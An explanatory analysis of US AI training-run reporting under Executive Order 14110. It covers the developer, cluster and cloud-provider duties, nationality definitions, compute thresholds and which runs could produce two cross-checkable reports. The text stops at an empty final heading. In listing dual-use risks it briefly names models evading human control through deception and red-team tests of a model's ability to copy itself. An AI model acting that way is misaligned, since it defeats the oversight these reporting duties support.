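# Developer and Cloud-Provider Reporting of AI Training under Executive Order 14110: Which Runs Could Be Cross-Checked

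## What did Executive Order 14110 ask developers, cluster owners and cloud providers to report?

US President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on artificial intelligence (AI), on 30 October 2023. In Section 4.2, he told the Secretary of Commerce to obtain reports from companies that build the largest AI models and from anyone who holds the very large computer clusters used to build them. He also told the Secretary to draft rules requiring US cloud companies to report foreign customers who rent machines for the same purpose. Commerce began collecting information from developers in January 2024 but never finalized its draft cloud rules.

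### Training runs, clusters and rented machines

An AI model is essentially a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine its output for a given input. In a training run, developers pass data through the model while an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the outputs. In the Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), the Commerce Department defined a training run broadly as "any process by which an AI model learns from data using computing power". This includes the long first stage, called pretraining, and later fine-tuning.

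Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations carried out during training. The order's main threshold was 10^26 operations. In September 2024 Commerce judged that this was more than the compute behind "all or virtually all models in use". AI chips typically do a multiplication and an addition together as one step. Commerce proposed to count that step as two operations, so a developer that counted it as one would halve its total.

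No single machine could finish a run of this size in a useful time, so developers use a computing cluster. This is a large number of machines, usually in one data centre, with network links fast enough for all of them to work on the same model. A cluster's speed is measured in operations per second, while a run is measured by its total number of operations. At a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second, the order's threshold for a reportable cluster, a run would take a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to reach 10^26 operations. Real runs take longer because clusters do not hold their theoretical peak. One can therefore infer little about a particular run from the speed of its cluster alone.

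A developer can own its cluster or rent one. The legal term for the rental business is Infrastructure as a Service (IaaS). The customer rents processing, storage or network capacity and can install its own software, including the operating system, while the provider maintains the hardware. The definition in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a proposed rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, covers both part of a shared machine and a whole machine reserved for one customer. A customer can also rent from a reseller, which rents its capacity from a provider.

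### Why a second report matters

When a developer trains on its own machines, there may be no outside record of the run. The developer itself counts the operations, decides which stages of training belong to the run, and works out whether the total has passed 10^26. Officials could not tell from its report alone whether it had made a mistake or left something out. The Defense Production Act, the statute behind the developer and cluster reports, allows the government to inspect a company's books and premises, as Commerce pointed out in the Federal Register. But the routine system that Commerce proposed there relied on emailed notifications and answers to written questions.

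When a developer rents computing capacity, the cloud provider keeps its own records, which the developer cannot alter. To bill the customer, the provider has to know how much capacity the customer had and for how long. The Bureau of Industry and Security defined an IaaS account as a formal business relationship "in which details of such transactions are recorded". It would also have required providers to collect foreign customers' means and source of payment, and the internet addresses from which they ran their accounts, with dates and times. Some of this was already common practice. Respondents to an earlier consultation told the Commerce Department that providers had no uniform set of customer data, but normally asked for an email address and a payment method.

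Such records show who the customer was and what they paid more clearly than what the chips were used for. Because the customer controls the software, a bill for several thousand chips does not by itself show whether the customer trained a new model, ran an existing one or did something unrelated to AI. The provider may know from the contract, or because its engineers helped set up the job, but otherwise it may have to infer the use.

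A training run is cross-checkable if its developer and an independent cloud provider both report it, because officials could then compare the two reports. Section 4.2 did not tell Commerce to make this comparison, and any overlap between the two sets of reports would have been incidental. The stated purpose of the developer and cluster reports was to "ensure and verify the continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI". The stated purpose of the cloud reports was to keep records of foreign transactions and help investigate foreign cyber actors.

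### The developer duty

Section 4.2(a)(i) of the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) applied the developer reporting duty to "Companies developing or demonstrating an intent to develop potential dual-use foundation models". The order defined a dual-use foundation model as one that is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters and suits a wide range of uses. The model must also perform well, or be easily modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Such tasks include helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model that met this definition was still covered if its developer added safeguards for end users.

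It is hard to know whether a model has such abilities before it is trained, so Biden tied the reporting duty to the amount of computation used in training. Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, with a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

These companies had to give the federal government, "on an ongoing basis", information on:

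- their current and planned training activities, including the physical and cybersecurity measures that protect the training process;
- who owns and who possesses the model weights, and how the company protects them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws and dangerous abilities, and what the company did to make the model safer.

The red-team results were to follow guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Until that guidance existed, companies had to describe any tests they had already run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence events, and a model's ability to copy itself. The first item also covered "planned" activities, so a company that intended to train a large model had to give the government information before the run began.

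Section 4.2(a)(i) of the order applied to "Companies" of any nationality, although summaries often say that it covered "US developers". Section 4.2(c), by contrast, specified "United States IaaS Providers". Commerce narrowed the developer duty in its September 2024 proposed rule, which would apply only to "covered U.S. persons". In the Federal Register notice, Commerce explained that this term includes "all U.S. persons subject to the reporting requirements" of section 4.2(a). That description is accurate, but it makes it easy to miss that the term leaves out any foreign company the order's wording would have included.

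### The cluster duty

Section 4.2(a)(ii) applied to a wider group. Any company, individual or other body that was buying or building a very large computing cluster, or already had one, had to report this, along with each cluster's location and total computing power.

Cluster owners did not have to report who used their clusters, or for what. A cloud company with a large enough data centre would have reported as the owner of the machines, and its report would have described the machines, not any customer's training run. The rule Commerce proposed in September 2024 includes cloud companies only as possible holders of clusters, or as developers if they train models themselves, and customers are not among the topics Commerce listed for its follow-up questions. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release for the proposal, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers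 and Compute Providers* (2024), announced mandatory reporting for "the world's leading AI developers and cloud providers", which a reader could easily take to mean that cloud companies would report on their customers.

### The cloud-provider duty

Biden used a separate provision, based on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, to seek reports about customers. In section 4.2(c), he found that an existing national emergency over foreign cyberattacks called for further steps, and he directed the Secretary of Commerce to propose regulations within 90 days. These would require a US infrastructure-as-a-service (IaaS) provider to report to the Secretary when "a foreign person transacts with" it to train a large AI model with abilities that could be used for malicious cyber activity. The interim test for such a model again included a threshold of 10^26 operations.

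The provider's report would have to at least identify the foreign customer and disclose the training run, and the Secretary of Commerce could ask for more. Unlike the developer's report, this minimum did not include test results or how the customer protects its weights. A US provider would also have to bar a foreign reseller from offering its services unless the reseller reported such training runs to the provider, which would pass the reports to Commerce. Section 4.2(d) gave Commerce 180 days to propose rules on how foreign resellers check the identity of their own foreign customers. Section 4.2(e) authorized the Secretary to carry out these requirements.

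Under Commerce's January 2024 proposed rule, a provider would have to report a transaction within 15 days of it occurring, or of learning that it had occurred. A foreign reseller would have the same 15 days to report to the provider, which would have to pass the report on within 30 days of the transaction. "Knowledge" included awareness of a high probability that a transaction had occurred, so a provider could not escape the requirement by avoiding the facts. The Bureau of Industry and Security gave examples of transactions that would have to be reported. In the simplest, a foreign corporation signs an agreement to train a sufficiently large model on a US provider's machines. In another, a US company invests in a foreign one partly through credits for its own computing infrastructure, with reason to believe that the recipient will use them to train such a model. The US company would have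 to report this even though the foreign developer was not an ordinary paying customer.

### What was binding and what was only proposed

Executive Order 14110 instructed federal agencies, so companies had no duty under it until the Commerce Department acted. Under section 4.2(a), the Secretary of Commerce "shall require" reports within 90 days. Under section 4.2(c), the Secretary had the same 90 days only to propose rules, which companies would not have to obey until Commerce had considered public comments and issued a final version.

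| Instrument | Date | Reports concerned | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | 30 October 2023 | All three duties | Bound Commerce |
| Mandatory survey | 26 January 2024 | Developers and clusters | Bound the companies that received it |
| January 2024 proposed rule | 29 January 2024, comments due 29 April | Cloud providers | None; never final |
| September 2024 proposed rule | 11 September 2024, comments due 11 October | Developers and clusters | None; never final |
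| Executive Order 14148 | 20 January 2025 | All three duties | Revoked Executive Order 14110 |

Only the survey obliged companies to report. Commerce sent it two days before the deadline to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop potential dual-use foundation models. Developers that Commerce had not identified received no survey, so its reach was narrower than the order's. At a Stanford University event, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said the administration would use the Defense Production Act to make technology companies tell the government about models trained with a significant amount of computing power, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024).

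Three days after the survey went out, officials described the developers' duty as already in force and the cloud providers' duty as only proposed. According to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024), developers "now must share this information" and must also report large clusters, while the cloud proposal "would, if finalized as proposed", require providers to alert the government. Biden had been less careful in his letter to Congress on the day he signed the order, reproduced in the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). He wrote that the cloud subsections "impose additional record-keeping and reporting requirements", although they imposed none on any company.

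By October 2024, according to the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024), developers had notified Commerce of their red-team results, their plans to train powerful models and the large clusters they possessed. The administration did not publish the reports, and the Defense Production Act required Commerce to treat such information as confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how complete the reports were.

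The September 2024 proposed rule would have turned the survey, which the bureau's press release called a "pilot survey", into a standing system. Each quarter, a covered US person would email Commerce about any run above 10^26 operations or any large cluster, including those planned for the next six months. Commerce would then send detailed questions and allow 30 days for answers. A company with nothing more to report would still have had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row. Commerce estimated that between zero and 15 companies were above the thresholds at the time. The Federal Register notice also added "Other information" on safety, reliability and national security risks to the three items that section 4.2(a)(i) of the order "mandates".

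Commerce finalised neither rule. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies, lists both as "not yet enacted". Its entry for the cloud proposal, *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, is based on a copy from March 2025, and its entry for the developer proposal, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, dates from November 2024. President Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148, published by the White House as *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). By then, Commerce had been under instruction to require reports from cloud providers for almost fifteen months, but no provider had ever had to file one under that instruction.

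## Which training runs would have produced two reports, one or none?

If Commerce had finalised both of its 2024 proposals as drafted, almost every large run would have produced one report or none. US developers would have reported their own runs, and US cloud providers would have reported the runs of their foreign customers. No one would have reported the runs of foreign developers who did not use US clouds.

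This division comes from how the two proposals define nationality. With one exception, the people and companies that had to file developer reports were the same ones whose runs cloud providers did not have to report. Two independent reports on the same run were possible only in unusual arrangements, such as a US company training a model for a foreign client on rented machines, and the drafting is unclear even in those cases.

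The cases below assume a run big enough to count under both proposals. They also assume that both became law, which neither did.

### Who counted as American and who as foreign

The definitions behind the cloud-provider duty are older than Biden's order. They come from the White House's *Executive Order 13984* (2021), in which President Donald Trump told Commerce to make US cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers. Section 5 of that order lists four kinds of United States person:

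- a US citizen;
- a lawful permanent resident;
- an entity organised under the laws of the United States or any jurisdiction within it, including the entity's foreign branches;
- any person located in the United States.

A foreign person is any person who is not on this list. "Person" means an individual or an entity, and "entity" includes corporations, partnerships, trusts and other organisations. Section 3(n) of Biden's order adopts this definition of a foreign person by reference. In January 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security repeated the wording in § 7.301 of its proposed rule on cloud providers.

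Commerce wrote a separate definition of "covered U.S. person" for the developer reports, in § 702.7(c) of the September 2024 proposal. The first three groups match the older list. In the Federal Register version, the fourth adds a word in brackets to read "any person (individual) located in the United States". An individual on US soil would count, whatever their nationality, but a foreign company would not become a covered U.S. person merely by being there.

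| Person or company | Has to file developer reports (September 2024) | Is a foreign customer for cloud reports (January 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| US citizen or permanent resident, anywhere | Yes | No |
| Company formed under US law, including its foreign branches | Yes | No |
| Any other individual in the United States | Yes | No |
| Company formed abroad but located in the United States | No | No |
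| Company formed and located abroad | No | Yes |
| Any other individual abroad | No | Yes |

In five of the six rows, exactly one of the two proposals applies. The treatment of a company outside the United States depends on which country's law it was formed under. A Delaware corporation with all its engineers in London would be American under both proposals. A British company staffed entirely by Americans in London would be foreign under the January proposal, and the company itself would have no duty under the September one.

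A branch is part of the same legal entity as its head office, so the London branch of a US company is still the US company. A subsidiary is a separate company with its own place of incorporation, even if the parent owns all of it. Neither proposal mentions subsidiaries in its definition of a US person. In *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024), the law firm Steptoe took this omission to suggest that subsidiaries of US companies had no duty to file developer reports. The wording supports that inference for subsidiaries formed abroad, but a subsidiary formed in the United States would be covered in its own right.

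Under the January proposal, a customer's owners also mattered. A beneficial owner is an individual who either exercises "substantial control" over a customer or owns or controls at least 25 percent of it, and a foreign beneficial owner is one who is not a US person. A foreign fund with a 30 percent stake would not be a beneficial owner because it is not an individual, but a person who controlled the customer through the fund might be. Commerce had not settled what "substantial control" meant and asked for comments on it.

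A US provider is any US person that offers an Infrastructure as a Service product, including US resellers, which are US persons who hold an account to offer the capacity to somebody else. A foreign person who does the same is a foreign reseller. Commerce estimated that there were between 25 and 1,837 US providers, a wide range because it did not know how many resellers would be affected. The upper figure includes every telecommunications reseller in the country, most of which probably do not resell cloud capacity.

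### The ordinary cases

In the table below, a US developer is a company formed under US law with only US beneficial owners. A foreign developer or foreign cloud is a company formed and located abroad. The foreign cloud also does not resell US capacity.

| Training run | Developer's report | Cloud-side report | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| US developer on its own machines | From the developer | None | One |
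| US developer on a US cloud | From the developer | None | One |
| US developer on a foreign cloud | From the developer | None | One |
| Foreign developer on a US cloud, directly | None | From the US provider | One |
| Foreign developer on a US cloud, through a foreign reseller | None | From the reseller, which the US provider forwards | One |
| Foreign developer on a foreign cloud, or on its own machines abroad | None | None | None |

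A US developer that rented from a US cloud provider would have been no easier to check than one that owned its machines. The provider would have had records of the rental but no duty to send Commerce anything about the training. Section 7.302(d)(1)(i) of the January proposal would have required the provider to use reasonable due diligence, and not just take the customer's word, to determine whether a potential customer and all its beneficial owners were US persons. The proposal provided that if they were, the whole subpart, including the training reports, "will not apply" to an account opened for that customer's use.

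To tell American customers from foreign ones, the provider would have had to collect names, payment details and other basic information from both. Commerce did not plan to use the data on Americans. The Bureau of Industry and Security asked for comments on whether providers should have to securely delete the data if only US persons had opened, owned and had access to the account.

A US developer would still have had to report a training run it conducted abroad. The September proposal applies to a covered U.S. person "conducting" a run of more than 10^26 operations, wherever the machines are. If a Californian company rented a data centre in Norway for such a run, it would have had to report it. The data centre's Norwegian owner would not have had to report if it had no US location, because it would not have been a US provider.

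For a foreign developer, the number of reports depended on the choice of cloud. A run on capacity from a foreign reseller counts as one report in the table, even though the report passes through two companies, because the US provider would not have to add its own account of the run.

Commerce had no direct power over most foreign resellers, so it planned to reach them through their suppliers. A US provider would have to make "all reasonable efforts" to ensure that its resellers complied. If it found signs that a reseller had not complied, it would have to notify the reseller and ask for written confirmation that the reseller had complied or fixed the problem. If the reseller still did not comply, the provider would have to stop supplying it until the reseller gave adequate assurances. The identity checks in the same proposal applied much more broadly than the training reports. *Governing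 Through the Cloud* (2024) notes that providers and their foreign resellers would have had to verify the identity of all foreign customers, whether or not they trained AI models.

A US reseller counts as a provider and would report directly to Commerce. Suppose a French developer rents from a small US reseller, which gets its machines from a large US cloud company. The reseller would have to report the run. The large company might have to report it too if it knew what the machines were for, because its own sale to the reseller would arguably be "for" a foreign person. If both reported, Commerce would have two accounts of the run, but none from the developer.

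The last row of the table drew criticism from the industry. SIIA (2024), a trade association whose members include cloud providers, said foreign customers could easily move their work to non-US clouds, where none of these rules would apply. It predicted that legitimate businesses would do this to avoid the paperwork, and that malicious ones would do it too. The association was arguing for lighter rules on its own members, but it was right about the law. A foreign developer that switched from a US cloud to an independent foreign one would have gone from one report to none.

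### Commerce's four examples

The examples in the January proposal show how Commerce expected the cloud-provider duty to work. They illustrate what it called a covered transaction, which is a deal made by a foreign person, or "for, or on behalf of" one, that might lead to the training of a sufficiently large and capable model. This wording is wider than Biden's instruction, which was about a foreign person who "transacts with" a US provider. "Transaction" also covered any transfer of value, including an investment or a merger.

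The first two examples each lead to one report. In the first, a foreign corporation rents a U.S. provider's machines, and the provider reports. In the second, a U.S. company invests in a foreign one, partly through computing credits, and the investor reports. Neither foreign company has to report, because neither is a covered U.S. person.

In the third example, Corporation A, a US person, agrees to train a model for Corporation B, a foreign person. The planned model is not powerful enough to make the deal a covered transaction. After training begins, changes to the procedure or new findings about the model's abilities give Corporation A reason to believe that the model will be powerful enough, and the deal becomes a covered transaction. Because Corporation A is also a US person conducting a training run, the September proposal would have required a developer report too, once the company had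 passed 10^26 operations or planned to within six months. Commerce would then have received two reports on the same run, both from Corporation A.

The fourth example has the same result but involves a third company. Corporation A again trains a model for a foreign client, this time on computing infrastructure "co-located in a facility owned by Corporation C". Co-location normally means that one company keeps its machines in another company's building and pays for space, power and cooling. Commerce specified that Corporation A is responsible for reporting the run. Corporation A would also owe a developer report. Corporation C, the only outsider with some view of the operation, would report nothing about the run.

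None of the four examples would therefore have produced reports from two independent parties. Two filings by the same company could still have been useful if different departments had prepared them and the figures disagreed. But if Corporation A had miscounted its operations or left out a stage of training, it would probably have made the same mistake in both.

There is also some doubt about whether Corporation A would have had to file the cloud report. Section 7.308 puts the duty on US providers, but in the third and fourth examples Commerce describes Corporation A only as "a U.S. person". A provider sells computing capacity on which customers can run software they choose, which is different from training a model to order and handing over the finished weights. Either Commerce assumed that Corporation A was in the cloud business, or it meant to treat training for a client as a cloud service.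 Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) took the examples at face value and listed training a dual-use foundation model for a foreign person among the covered transactions. If Corporation A was not a provider, it would have had to file only the developer report.

### Arrangements that could have led to two independent reports

A few arrangements might have produced two reports, one from the developer and one from a cloud company. Whether they would have depends on how one reads the drafts, and Commerce never ruled on any of them.

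**A foreign client and a rented cluster.** Suppose Corporation C in the fourth example is a US cloud provider that rents out machines as well as floor space. Corporation A would still have had to file a developer report, since it is a US company conducting the run. Corporation C would have been selling capacity to a US company, but for a model that a foreign client had ordered. That looks like a transaction "for, or on behalf of" a foreign person, which Corporation C would have had to report if it knew about the client. Commerce would then have received reports from two businesses, neither of which controlled the other's records.

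The first of two difficulties with this reading is that § 7.302 would exempt an account from the subpart if it was "opened for use by that U.S. person" and all the beneficial owners were American. Corporation A would be the only user of the machines, even though it used them to fill a foreign order, so the exemption would seem to apply. The words "for, or on behalf of" would then have very little effect on such accounts. One could answer that an account opened to serve a foreign client is not really for Corporation A's own use. Commerce did not say which provision should prevail.

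The second, practical difficulty is that Corporation C might never learn that there was a foreign client. According to SIIA, cloud providers normally see only how much capacity a customer uses and on what kind of infrastructure. A provider that did not know about the client, and had not deliberately avoided finding out, would have had nothing to report.

**A US developer with a foreign owner.** Suppose an AI company formed in Delaware rents its machines from a US cloud provider. One co-founder owns 30 percent of the shares, lives in Toronto, and is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident. The company is a covered U.S. person and would have to report its own runs. Because the co-founder is a foreign beneficial owner, the exemption in § 7.302 does not apply, and the provider would have to verify the co-founder's identity.

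It is less clear whether the provider would also have to report the company's training runs. The customer is a US person, and a company normally acts for itself, not for each of its shareholders. On this view, a run by the Delaware company is not "on behalf of" its co-founder, and only the developer would report it. But the proposed report form suggests that the provider would have to report it too, because the form requires the name of "the foreign customer or foreign beneficial owner of the customer". The words after "or" would add little if providers only had to report foreign customers, especially as the form separately requires the beneficial owners of any customer that is a company. Commerce seems to have expected at least some reports in which the only foreigner was an owner.

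If the wider reading is right, this overlap would have been the most likely to occur in practice, because it requires only an investor or founder abroad. It would still have been narrow. If the co-founder moved to San Francisco, they would become a US person by location, and the overlap would disappear. Many large companies also have no individual owner with close to 25 percent, so whether the overlap applied to them would have depended on the unfinished definition of substantial control.

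If a US developer's Irish subsidiary had rented computing from a US cloud provider to train a model, the provider would have had to report the run because its customer was foreign. The subsidiary was not a covered U.S. person and would not have owed a developer report, so there would have been one report. If the parent's engineers in California had run the job on the subsidiary's account, the parent could well have been "conducting" the run and would then have had to report it too, making two reports. Commerce did not define "conducting", and large companies often divide such work between several legal entities. A company could have influenced the number of reports by choosing which entity signed the cloud contract and which employed the engineers.

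**A US developer that rents through a foreign reseller.** The developer would report this run. The reseller would not have to report it under the reseller provisions, because its customer is American. But the reseller is itself a foreign person buying capacity from a US provider. Taken literally, that purchase is a transaction "by" a foreign person which results in the training of a large model, so the US provider would also have to report the run if it knew about it. Commerce probably did not intend this. It had written separate provisions for resellers, which concern their foreign customers, and Biden's order describes a foreign person who transacts with a provider in order "to train" a model, which a reseller that only passes on capacity does not do.

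Most of these possible overlaps depend on the words "could result", which the industry wanted Commerce to remove. SIIA objected that almost any purchase of computing capacity "could result" in the training of a large model at some point, and that providers would have to investigate nearly every customer and anyone else who might use the account. It asked Commerce to limit covered transactions to use "by a foreign person that results in the training of a large model". The objection is partly fair, because § 7.308 does not say how likely the training has to be. But with the change, a provider would not have had to report a US company that trained a model for a foreign client, or one whose only foreign connection was an owner. The two duties would have overlapped less, and Commerce would have lost most of its few chances of a second report.

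### Runs that might have escaped both duties

Besides runs by foreign developers on independent foreign clouds, two groups of runs could have gone unreported, one depending on who counted as a US provider and the other on who counted as a foreign customer.

#### Foreign subsidiaries of US cloud companies

In its commentary on the January proposal, Commerce said that it did not consider a foreign subsidiary of a US provider to be a US provider, but the definition in § 7.301 does not include this exclusion. Several respondents to a consultation that began in September 2021 had asked for the exclusion. They argued that covering subsidiaries would go beyond Executive Order 13984, which addressed threats to the United States from US cloud products, not from those offered by foreign subsidiaries. Morrison Foerster treated the matter as still open and wrote that the bureau "may later clarify" it.

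The respondents had a good argument about the provider. Under the 2021 order, a provider has to be a US person, and a company formed and located in Ireland is not one. Their argument about the product was weaker. The order defines a US cloud product as one that a US person owns or that anyone operates on US territory, so servers in Dublin that belong directly to a US company would qualify.

The effect on reporting would have depended on how a cloud company arranged its business. Suppose a German developer signs a contract with the Irish subsidiary of a US cloud company. If the subsidiary owns the servers, no US provider is involved and nobody reports the run. If the American parent owns the servers and the subsidiary holds an account with it to resell the capacity, the subsidiary fits the definition of a foreign reseller. It would have to report the German developer to its parent, which would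 pass the report to Commerce. The developer might notice no difference between the two services. Commerce did not discuss the second arrangement when it explained the exclusion.

A US developer that rented from the same Irish subsidiary would still have had to report its own run. The gap therefore affected only foreign developers, whom the cloud reports were supposed to cover.

#### Foreign companies located in the United States

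The row with two negative answers in the table of definitions shows the other gap. Suppose engineers form an AI company under Cayman Islands law but run it from an office in San Francisco. The company rents a cluster from a US cloud provider and trains a model with more than 10^26 operations.

Under the September proposal, the company is not a covered U.S. person, because it was not formed under US law and the fourth group in the definition includes only individuals. Under the January proposal, the company is a US person, because "any person located in the United States" includes entities, so the provider does not have a foreign customer. If all the company's beneficial owners live in the United States, they are US persons too, and the provider does not have to report. If one of them is a foreigner living abroad, the provider might have to report, for the same uncertain reasons as with the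 Delaware company and its co-founder in Toronto.

Two law firms read the September definition in a way that would close this gap. Steptoe listed "entities located within the United States" among the covered U.S. persons, and Winston & Strawn's *Commerce Prepares For An AI Warfare Future With Quarterly Reports* (2024) describes the last group as any other person in the United States, "including entities". Such a clause would usually mean this, and Commerce may have intended it. But the reading is hard to reconcile with the bracketed word "(individual)". Commerce used it in both the proposed regulation and its explanation of the term, so it is unlikely to be a mistake, though Commerce did not explain why it had added the word.

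One could also argue that the Cayman company's engineers in San Francisco might each owe a report if they personally "conduct" the run, since they are individuals located in the United States. This reading is strained, because Commerce expected its reports to come from "well-resourced technology companies" and there is no sign that it wanted quarterly reports from their employees.

How many runs could have gone unreported depends on what makes a company "located" in the United States, which neither proposal defines. In a note on the January proposal, Steptoe (2024) warned that the clause might cover many non-US companies with activities or operations in the country. The firm was discussing which cloud companies would have to comply. A foreign cloud company with a US location would count as a US provider and have to report its own foreign customers. But the same definition also decides which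 customers are foreign. If a sales office in New York were enough, a large European or Asian developer with such an office would no longer be a foreign customer, and US clouds would not have to report its runs. The fourth row of the table of ordinary cases would then change from one report to none for many of the companies that Commerce most wanted to know about. Commerce is very unlikely to have accepted that result, and could have avoided it by tying location to a company's headquarters.

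If the Cayman company had built a cluster instead of renting one, it would not have had to report the cluster either, because the September proposal uses the same definition for cluster reports.

#### Hidden customers

Other runs would have gone unreported because someone hid who was behind them. SIIA argued that malicious actors could use false identities, or deal through third parties that masked an account's real owners. If a foreign developer set up a US front company and concealed who controlled it, the cloud provider might conclude in good faith that its customer was American and report nothing. The front company would owe a developer report because it was formed under US law, but a foreign developer that had hidden its control to avoid the cloud report would be unlikely to have the company file one.

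### If "companies" included foreign ones

This analysis follows Commerce's decision to limit developers' reporting duty to covered U.S. persons. The order itself says "companies", and the table would change a good deal if that included foreign companies.

The narrower reading was in use before Commerce adopted it in a proposed rule. Seven months earlier, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) said that the order required "U.S. AI companies" to notify the government. Commerce explained its choice only indirectly. It said in the Federal Register that it was collecting information from US companies because the government needed to know what US industry could supply for national defence. A foreign developer with no US operations has little bearing on what US industry can supply.

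The order's wording favours the wider reading, since Biden specified nationality for cloud providers and their customers but not for developers. Commerce's definition of a company in the September proposal also has no nationality limit, and it includes universities and research centres.

If foreign companies had also had to report, a foreign developer's run on a US cloud would have produced two reports instead of one, whether the developer rented directly or through a foreign reseller. A foreign developer's run on a foreign cloud would have produced one report instead of none. The Cayman company in San Francisco and the German customer of the Irish subsidiary would both have had to report their own runs. US developers would still have been the only source on their own runs in all three of their rows. The government could therefore have checked foreign developers' reports against their cloud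 providers' reports when they used US clouds, but it could not have checked US developers' reports this way.

The first of Commerce's four examples would become a clear case of two independent reports, one from the foreign developer and one from the US provider. The second is less clear because the US company supplying the computing credits also owns part of the developer, and so has an interest in its success.

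Commerce would have had trouble enforcing such a duty against a developer with no staff, office or assets in the United States. A developer that trained on its own machines in its own country could have ignored the request, and Commerce might never have known about the run. A developer renting from a US cloud would have found it harder to stay silent, because the provider's report would have named the developer to Commerce, and officials could have seen that it had filed nothing.

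## Did the two duties use the same size threshold?

Both duties started from a threshold of 10^26 operations, but the cloud-provider duty covered only runs on a single very large cluster. The developer duty had no such condition, and its threshold was much lower for models trained mainly on biological data. Commerce's 2024 proposals made the tests differ more, so a run could count under one duty and not the other even when the customer's nationality did not rule out reporting.

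Section 4.2(b) of the order covered any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations (arithmetic on whole numbers or decimals). It also covered models trained with more than 10^23 operations if developers used "primarily biological sequence data", such as DNA or protein sequences. Neither threshold depended on the kind of computing cluster used for training.

Section 4.2(c)(iii) set a test for cloud providers to use until Commerce decided which models could help with cyberattacks. A model met the test if it required more than 10^26 operations and the customer trained it on a cluster with all its machines in one data centre, network links of over 100 gigabits per second (Gbit/s), and a theoretical maximum speed of 10^20 operations per second. Owners had to report clusters that fit the same description.

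Biden set no biological threshold for providers. He gave no reason, but the cloud-provider duty was based on an emergency declared over cyberattacks, and a model trained on protein sequences would be little help in breaking into computers.

| | Developers, order | Developers, September 2024 proposal | Providers, order's interim test | Providers, January 2024 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Over 10^26 | Over 10^26 | Over 10^26 | No number yet |
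| Mainly biological data | Over 10^23 | Left to a separate survey | No lower threshold | No lower threshold |
| Cluster used for the run | Any | Any | One data centre, over 100 Gbit/s, 10^20 operations per second | No condition yet |

Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip at the time, can perform at most about 10^15 operations per second with 16-bit numbers. At 40 percent of that speed, 100,000 H100s would reach 10^26 operations in about a month, and 100 would reach 10^23 in the same time.

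### What Commerce changed in 2024

In September 2024 Commerce proposed keeping the developer threshold at 10^26 operations but applying it to a training run instead of a model. The change matters when a developer trains a model in stages. If it uses 8×10^25 operations for pretraining and 3×10^25 for fine-tuning, the total of 1.1×10^26 exceeds the order's threshold. It exceeds the proposed threshold only if the two stages count as one run.

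The definition in the Federal Register counts fine-tuning as training but does not say whether to add up the compute from each stage. CCIA (2024), a trade association for computer and internet companies, complained that the definition was unclear and asked Commerce to list the activities that developers would not have to report.

Commerce also left the lower threshold for models trained on biological data out of the proposal. It wrote that these models "will be addressed in a separate survey", but did not say when it would send the survey or to whom. The proposed regulation would still have covered a training run on biological data that used more than 10^26 operations, because it applies to "any AI model training run" of that size.

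For cluster reports, Commerce dropped the requirement that the machines be in one data centre and raised the networking threshold to 300 Gbit/s, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2024) noted. It also told owners to calculate a cluster's speed "without sparsity", which means without assuming that the chips skip multiplications by zero. Some AI chips can do this, and manufacturers may advertise a higher peak speed that assumes it.

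Commerce did not explain these changes or apply them to the provider's interim test. A cluster with 200 Gbit/s links could therefore have been big enough for a provider to report a customer's run on it, even though its owner did not have to report the cluster itself.

Commerce's January proposal gave providers no numerical threshold. Its Bureau of Industry and Security defined a reportable model as one that could help with malicious cyber activity and that either met the technical conditions for a dual-use foundation model or had other "technical parameters of concern". The bureau would set the exact conditions later in interpretive rules, which US agencies can normally issue without public comment. It explained that the technology was developing fast and that Biden had told it to keep the conditions up to date.

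The bureau suggested that these conditions might include a limit on the compute used "to pre-train the model". Providers would then have left out fine-tuning, which developers had to count. The January proposal never became final, so the order's interim test remained the only numerical test for providers.

The software industry association BSA (2024) objected that "technical parameters of concern" was too imprecise and asked for a plain compute threshold, such as 10^26 operations. This would have removed the cluster condition and aligned the main tests for the two duties.

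### How to count an operation

Two companies can agree on a threshold and still disagree about whether a run has passed it. The order defines a floating-point operation as "any mathematical operation or assignment" involving floating-point numbers. Taken literally, "assignment" would include storing a number in memory, which developers do not normally count. The definition also treats operations on 8-bit and 32-bit numbers the same, although 8-bit operations take much less work.

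In September, Commerce specified that each combined multiply-and-add step counts as two operations, in line with what it called industry conventions. The January proposal has no such rule, although providers would have had to estimate a run's total operations. A provider that counted each step as one operation would estimate a developer's run of 1.6×10^26 operations at 8×10^25 and conclude that it was too small to report.

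In its comment on the September proposal, SIIA (2024) warned that training compute could be calculated in various ways. It asked Commerce to follow principles agreed by members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, and CCIA also recommended drawing on them. According to SIIA, the members agreed on these principles only after Commerce sent out its January survey, so the companies that answered the survey may not all have calculated compute in the same way.

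### Two runs that show the difference

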